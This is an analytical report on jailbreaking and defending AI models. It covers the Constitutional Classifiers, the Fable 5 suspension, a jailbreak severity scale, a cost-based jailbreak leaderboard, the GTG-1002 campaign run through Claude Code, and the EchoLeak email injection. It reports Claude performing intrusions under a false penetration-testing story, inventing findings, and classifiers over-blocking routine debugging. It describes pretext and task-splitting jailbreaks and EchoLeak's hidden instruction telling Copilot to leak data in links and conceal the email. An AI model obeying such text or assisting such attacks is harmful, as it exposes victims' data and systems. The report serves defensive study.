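Anthropic published an early version of these defences in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. It allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but forbids one for mustard gas. A language model turned the list into many example requests and answers, then translated them, reworded them and put them into the form of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. To cover a new threat, the company can edit the list and generate more examples.

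The researchers tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could make a guarded Claude model answer ten forbidden questions with one technique. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power for everyday use.

A revised version was more practical. Computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 10,000 in all, succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

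Anthropic then opened this version to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% was an average over prompts prepared in advance, so it didn't measure how well people would do by adapting their attacks to the system's responses.

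Another weakness of the first output classifier was that it checked the answer without the request. An attacker could ask the model to replace dangerous words with harmless ones, and the answer would look innocent by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the request and the answer together. Running it on every exchange would take a lot of compute, so a lighter check screens all traffic first and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. This lighter check includes a probe that uses the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway.

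This arrangement used one-fortieth of the computing power that the exchange classifier needed on its own, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute jailbroke every system it tested, but that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some well-guarded models within six months. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies attributes the increased resistance to engineering effort.

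Early in 2026 Davies and colleagues at the institute automated the search for jailbreaks. Their method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, learns only from whether the classifier blocked each attempt. It produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers without human help. The search triggers a great many blocks, so a company that reviews an account's whole history can notice it even if the finished jailbreak passes every check. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks.

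### From release to suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, with classifiers meant to prevent access to those skills. If the classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

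The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

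Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite classifiers meant to stop it from looking for them. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, PBS reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several tense calls with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials felt that Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security problem, according to IAPP's summary of a Politico account.

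The two sides describe these calls differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak and that the administration then acted reluctantly (Fortune, 14 June 2026). According to a source cited in Fortune (18 June 2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak simple and argued that other available models could do the same things. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the administration was also motivated by fear that China would use the model or copy its abilities by training on its answers.

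At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order under powers the government more often uses for chips and weapons. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

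### What the jailbreak produced

Amazon's report isn't public. The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and advises the Commerce Department on technology. Anthropic had given her a copy of the report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she says the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and some new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

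Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thinks nobody can remove that ability from the model without making it worse at defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic referred to a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be what Moussouris calls a test script. Testing a repair often requires attempting the attack it should stop, and the same script could be used to exploit the flaw on someone else's server.

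Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models to test whether the results depended on Fable 5. Several models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported results gave an attacker nothing new. It doesn't establish what the technique could have achieved on unfamiliar code with harder flaws, where Fable 5's extra skill would matter.

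That second question seems to have worried the government more. *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that users could get around the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the abilities of Mythos. The NSA hasn't published its evidence. Anthropic replied that the technique reached only into the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

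Dozens of security practitioners sided with Moussouris in an open letter on 15 June. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that OpenAI's comparable Daybreak model faced no restriction. Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed, so their letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what the researchers found. Senator Mark Warner thinks export limits on advanced models may sometimes be justified, but he objected to a decision made without clear rules and questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced it.

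### The return, and the price in false alarms

On 18 June, officials told reporters that Anthropic would have to fix the problem and stop arguing that it was exaggerated, according to 张. They also wanted the company to search all its advanced models for jailbreaks and report what it found, because the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre lacked the staff to do it. 张 and the experts cited in the article interpreted this as a demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass, which they considered technically impossible.

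The government eventually accepted less. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that, after talks that also involved the NSA, the Treasury and the White House science office, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's AI centre tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong".

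The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new techniques or variations designed to evade it. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic itself lists as benign uses. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would hinder defenders, and on 2 July she published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

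In August, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's blocks on biology by about 85% to cut false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the reduction implies that the original safeguards had blocked a lot of ordinary biology.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic drew a practical lesson from the suspension. Developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates four things and adds up the points:

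- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker models.
- Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the sum of its points gives a provisional level. Scorers may raise that level if they think the points understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

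Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find it before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would fit the description of 4, the top score for capability gain, because finding an unknown critical flaw in software that runs almost everywhere is expert work with severe consequences if misused.

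The other three scores depend on the technique. If it finds only this flaw, its breadth is 0. Its ease score is high if it works on the first prompt and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. It gets full points for discoverability if it is already public, and none if a trusted researcher found it after months of work and kept it confidential. A narrow, laborious and secret jailbreak could therefore get nearly all its points from capability gain, and its total might look modest for a flaw of this size. The rule about raising the level covers that case, since one of the listed grounds is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

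Suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. Its output is the same as before, but every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the attacker could have got the same result from a free tool. The capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to the help attackers can already get from other available models. If a company releases an open-weight model that is good at hacking and easy to jailbreak, attackers have more help than before. A jailbreak that gets the same level of help from a closed model then has a smaller capability gain, because attackers could use the open model instead. The scale is therefore useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but it is a poor guide to the total danger from all of them.

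### Who does the scoring

The scale's rating of the jailbreak in Amazon's report depends on which side is right. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the NSA is right that the technique gave access to Mythos's abilities, the gain is above zero and the other three scores count too. Those scores could be high, because asking a model to fix code is easy and so is coming across the idea. To settle the rating, the two sides would have to agree whether to test models on the reported flaws alone or on harder ones as well.

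A developer has reasons to prefer the low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so admitting a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. After June, a high score could also bring a government order. A written record that a company knew of a serious danger might also help people who later sue it for negligence.

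The ban on lowering a level offers limited protection, because a developer can still reach a low level by giving low scores on the four axes. Capability gain leaves the most room for this, since the scorer chooses which other models to compare, how hard to push them and how much expert help to give them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent judge. A developer could overrule the judge only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

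The authors also have a stake in this. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the developers. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### FAR.AI's ranking by cost

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard runs the same attacks on every company's model, so it doesn't rely on the developers' own judgement. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a gap in a fictional manual. The others add a persona or a false authority, encode the text, or send a follow-up message. The 67 building blocks can combine in more than 100 million ways.

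The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. They tried each on a few requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Combinations that succeeded at least half the time went on to a larger set, and the survivors faced all 72 requests in an area. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The results from July were:

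| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost of finding a working combination is roughly the price of testing one combination divided by the share that work. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations worked, so the $58 cost works out to about $3.65 per combination tested. The full method also corrects for near-duplicate combinations. These prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

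The technical report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough for an attack that works on Grok in every area tested. The report counts a jailbreak even if it works in only one area, as most of those found at random did. The expert's combinations yielded ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5.

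For the two strongest models, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. After 1,000 random combinations failed, up to about 0.4% of all combinations could still work, or 400,000 jailbreaks in a space of 100 million. The failure of the expert's 500 combinations makes this less likely, because the same combinations often worked on the other two models.

The automated judge probably missed some successes too. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates held for every combination, a jailbreak with a true success rate of 90% would have an expected measured rate of

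0.764 × 90% + 0.023 × 10% ≈ 69%

and would fall short of the 75% bar. The judge must have done better than that on the clearest answers, since hundreds of combinations passed. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. The error rate for missed successes on Claude and GPT models is hard to know, because the human labellers had so few successes to check.

The ranking also leaves out adaptive attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which change according to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded them because of their cost, and say that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The test is therefore convincing evidence that Grok and Gemini lacked defences that other companies already had, but much weaker evidence of how well Fable 5 would withstand a patient specialist. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful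 answers were correct.

An attacker who fails with Claude can try Grok next. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Knight in an interview for WIRED that some companies clearly know how to stop at least these attacks, and that the question is why others don't.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They gave no success rate and didn't describe the method. Gleave's own institute, FAR.AI, had announced its ranking five days earlier. The claim is compatible with that ranking, which tested only fixed combinations.

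Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI found none in mid-July. Readers have to take such statements partly on trust. Publishing a working jailbreak would let others use it before the company fixes the flaw, while keeping it secret prevents outsiders from judging how serious it was. Moussouris and her critics faced this problem with Amazon's report.

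The rules for reporting jailbreaks add to the secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report them. Both companies run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them from discussing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

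Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and points users to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but had no way to describe a jailbreak method.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a different kind of channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two channels better than the size of the danger does.

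They propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse, rather than the developer, would score the severity of each reported jailbreak by a common standard. It would warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and the companies would get a limited period to fix the fault before the researcher could publish. In July researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's existing process, though companies can still choose whether to respond.

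## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

Researchers jailbroke Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 to test their safeguards. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found people using a jailbreak to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group succeeded in "a handful" of cases.

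The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer and work through a long task in many steps. The group built a software framework around it that gave the agent jobs, stored the results and started the next job. Claude mostly ran free hacking programs that professional security testers also use. According to Anthropic, the group put its effort into connecting these programs to the model and invented little.

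### Who did the work

Anthropic divides the campaign into stages, and people stepped in at only a few of them:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the organisations |
| Exploring their systems | Almost everything | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses and prepared the attack | Approved the attack |
| Using stolen passwords | Collected and tested them | Reviewed them and approved access to sensitive systems |
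| Taking data | Searched, sorted and summarised it | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Everything | Nothing |

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. According to the company's announcement, humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

The percentage depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was between 1% and 14%, but people chose whom to attack, whether to break in and what to steal.

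In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's behaviour to a public catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several accounts that the researchers considered low-risk used more than 30.

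GTG-1002 still got the maximum risk score of 100, because its framework let the model carry out one stage after another by itself. Most of the other attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks. Of the 832 attackers, 560 used it to help write malware, but only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The score is Anthropic's own and depends partly on Claude's grading of each attacker's skill, so it is more useful for ranking cases than for measuring danger.

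### A false story and a divided task

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators lied. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. (In the announcement's version, they told Claude that it worked for such a firm.) Companies hire outsiders to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. The lie implied that the targets had consented, which would have made the work legal.

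Attackers have used similar stories on other models. Google describes one who asked its model Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer that the attacker had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the attacker claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which people break into practice systems, and got useful help. The story worked well enough that the attacker kept using it for several weeks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group called UNC2814 that told Gemini to act as a security expert and help audit a router's software. Unlike a computer-generated suffix or a prefilled answer, these stories take no technical skill. They are also hard to train against, because honest users write the same sentences.

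Besides telling this lie, GTG-1002 hid the overall task. Its framework broke each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Researchers call this task decomposition, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

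People can also split a malicious task into steps by hand. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking operators who couldn't get ChatGPT to write malware by asking directly and then asked for help with the code one step at a time.

### Why one step reveals so little

Suppose the invented hospital hires a firm to test its network. The firm asks a model to list which of the hospital's computers can be reached from the internet, check whether an old password still works, and summarise what a database contains. A spy would make the same three requests. The text doesn't show who is asking, as with Fable 5's dual-use requests.

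A recipe for a nerve agent, by contrast, is dangerous whoever reads it, so an output classifier can still catch it after a jailbreak. In the hospital case, the classifier would be checking a list of computers, a login result and a database summary, all of which a real tester needs.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a monitor loses by looking at one step at a time. Suppose that there is one attacker for every 1,000 honest testers, and that each step in the work is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a tester. If the steps count as independent evidence, then after n of them

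odds of an attacker = (1 / 1,000) × 2ⁿ

The probability that the customer is an attacker is 0.2% after one step, about 51% after ten, and 97% after fifteen. A classifier that judges each request separately never gets above 0.2%, so it would have to block 500 honest requests to stop one from an attacker. If an attacker divides the fifteen steps evenly among three accounts, a monitor that tracks each account separately would reach only about 3%.

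Real steps probably give less evidence than this, because a proper penetration test involves most of the same actions in much the same order. A step that is equally likely from either customer doesn't change the odds. The pattern of the work may be better evidence, such as one customer investigating thirty unrelated organisations at several requests per second. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

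Dividing the task doesn't fully explain why Claude cooperated. Anthropic also says that Claude kept track of campaigns over several days, sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and wrote records that let other operators take over. To sort the data that way, Claude had to see more than a harmless fragment of the operation. The story about testing may have covered those jobs too, or Claude may have continued despite signs that the story was false. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the prompts.

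### Invented passwords and other limits

Claude's errors made the operation less efficient. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of these errors take an attacker more work to catch than others. A program can test a password in seconds by trying to log in, but someone who knows the subject may have to judge whether a document is really secret. More reliable models would reduce this work, so these errors are likely to limit attackers less over time.

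Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning an account doesn't remove an attacker from a victim's network, and Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had given other teams lasting access after collecting the information it wanted.

### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or files that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that Anthropic had given none and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. A consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack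 paper mounts*.

According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that AI had done 80–90% of the work and wanted to see logs. SC Media saw reasons to wait, noting that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak and that governments have to coordinate before they publicly blame anyone.

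Anthropic had already conceded Beaumont's point about the techniques, since its report says that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. It considered the model's role in running them to be new. Its main evidence is speed. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to type. (The announcement originally said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) The speed is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but it doesn't establish how many of the choices Claude made and how many the operators had written into the framework.

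Anthropic's later publications answer some of the criticism. Guru and colleagues add that Claude changed its approach when it met unexpected systems, which a fixed script could not easily do. They also say that a person directed the final transfer of stolen data. These details come from the same private records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does include indicators of compromise for several other groups.

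Other organisations have since seen attackers use agents in similar ways. Google, for instance, found a suspected Chinese group using two agent-based hacking tools against a Japanese technology firm. These cases make Anthropic's general account more believable, but they can't confirm its figure of 80–90% for GTG-1002.

### Stolen accounts and open models

A year later, attackers don't necessarily have to deceive a model to get its help. Some use a stolen account or buy access to one. This hides who they are, charges the cost to somebody else and makes bans less of a problem. The safeguards remain, because the same model and classifiers still handle the requests. If attackers run an open-weight model themselves, no company can ban them or stop them from removing the model's refusals.

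On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is how programs send requests to a company's model. The frameworks resemble the one that GTG-1002 had to build, but their makers meant them for authorised testing, and anyone can now download several of them.

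The NCSC said that the attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses and that the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. But the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. For now they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In Martin's account, the agency doesn't mention jailbreaks.

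Open models have become good enough for much of this work. Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, the model was competitive with closed models released one or two months earlier, but it was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. That gap has probably mattered less since the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is good at exploiting flaws.

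Attackers value other people's accounts, as Anthropic's own cases illustrate. In a September 2026 report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic said that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One French-speaking activist, working alone, tried to break into 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. The activist's software rotated the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

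A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 exploited the demand for cheap access to Claude. It sold discounted access, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude login details.

These cases include much more detail about how attackers got access to Claude than about how they got past its refusals. Claude may have rarely refused, because many of their requests looked like ordinary programming. Anthropic may also prefer not to publish the methods that worked.

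People still buy access to jailbroken commercial models. In February 2026 Google described Xanthorox, a service that its sellers advertise to criminals as an independent model but that runs on jailbroken commercial ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves. Yet the people behind the two propaganda campaigns in that report connected to ChatGPT from China through VPNs. OpenAI couldn't determine why they preferred ChatGPT.

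Attackers may also use several models in one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. If one model refuses a request, they can take it to another and still use the first for everything else. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a partial refusal. ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

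It is hard to say how common each route is. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and no company sees the requests that attackers send to a model on their own computers, so company reports are bound to underestimate the use of open models. Investigators on the victims' side often can't identify the model. Google found a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw and concluded from its style, including an invented severity score, that an AI model had helped write it. Google didn't think the model was Gemini but didn't name another.

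Jailbreaking probably matters most to attackers who need something that open models can't yet do well. Someone who only wants to exploit well-known weaknesses has much less reason to jailbreak a guarded model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that attackers were using its models to work faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a more worrying case, in which a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, set Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

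Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their usefulness to attackers. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and only selected organisations could use Mythos.

### What refusals cost defenders

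Anthropic argues that the abilities the spies used are also crucial for defence, and its own investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. In June 2026 the NCSC's director of operations said that the latest models were "democratizing" penetration testing within the British government (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*).

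Most people who tell Claude they are security testers are telling the truth. Training Claude to disbelieve all of them would be the simplest way to stop the lie that GTG-1002 told, but honest testers would lose the model's help, as some programmers did when Fable 5's new classifier began to block routine debugging. An attacker who gets a refusal can switch to a stolen account. A hospital's security team can legally run an open-weight model instead, but it needs the hardware and staff to do so, and it gives up whatever the closed model does better.

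Anthropic has tried to ease this conflict by checking customers as well as requests. Guru and colleagues say that high-risk dual-use work now goes through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders continue.

By verifying a customer, Anthropic learns who they are, but not whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. A thief who stole a verified firm's API key might also get the firm's permissions. The same person can also be both an attacker and a defender. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's 2026 report had broken into two companies and tried to extort them, and also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them.

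## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Unlike GTG-1002's operators, who lied to Claude in their own messages, an attacker who uses indirect prompt injection never has to message the model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's private data by sending one of its employees an email. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, such as Outlook and Teams, and it bases its answers on emails and files that the employee can open.

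Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which completed a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The fix ran on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Aim Labs published its findings, and Microsoft issued an advisory under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

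### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack step by step. At the invented hospital, it would start with the attacker sending a doctor a text-only email. Some days later, the doctor asks Copilot a question about a patient. Copilot searches the doctor's emails and files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search picks up the attacker's email, the model processes it in the same sequence of tokens as the patient's records.

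The email told Copilot to take the most sensitive details it could find and put them into a web address. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such instructions, and it would have flagged an obvious one. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a normal business request to the human recipient. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer wouldn't reveal where the instructions came from.

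The data still had to leave the hospital. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, but its answers could include links. A web address can have extra text at the end, and the server that receives the request can log the full address. If the address ends with a patient's test result, the server's owner can read the result in the log. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.

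The doctor would have had to click a link, but the program that displays the answer loads images automatically. Microsoft had also restricted images to a list of approved addresses. One of them belonged to Microsoft's Teams service, which would fetch a page from anywhere on request. The doctor would have seen at most a broken image while their computer sent a request containing the private data to this service, which forwarded it to the attacker's server.

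Researchers call such an attack "zero-click". The doctor still has to ask Copilot something, and the search has to retrieve the attacker's email, so a single email may fail. An attacker can easily improve the odds by sending several emails on different subjects.

Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which data leaks when the user clicks a link. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. That is true only of the researchers' own demonstration, since nobody is known to have stolen a customer's data this way. But a victim would have noticed very little, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that no theft took place.

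### Why Microsoft couldn't simply filter out the instruction

Greshake and colleagues described this kind of attack in 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research on prompt injection had mostly concerned users who typed the malicious text themselves. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, so that an innocent user would trigger the attack. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules.

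Databases can prevent SQL injection by receiving data separately from commands. Copilot had no such separation, so the model had to infer from the text which parts were instructions.

Checking the form of the text doesn't help much either. A website can reject a date of birth that contains letters, but an email may contain any sentence. "Please compile the project files" is a normal request between colleagues. It becomes an attack only when an assistant with access to the files acts on it for a stranger. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data the sender has no right to see.

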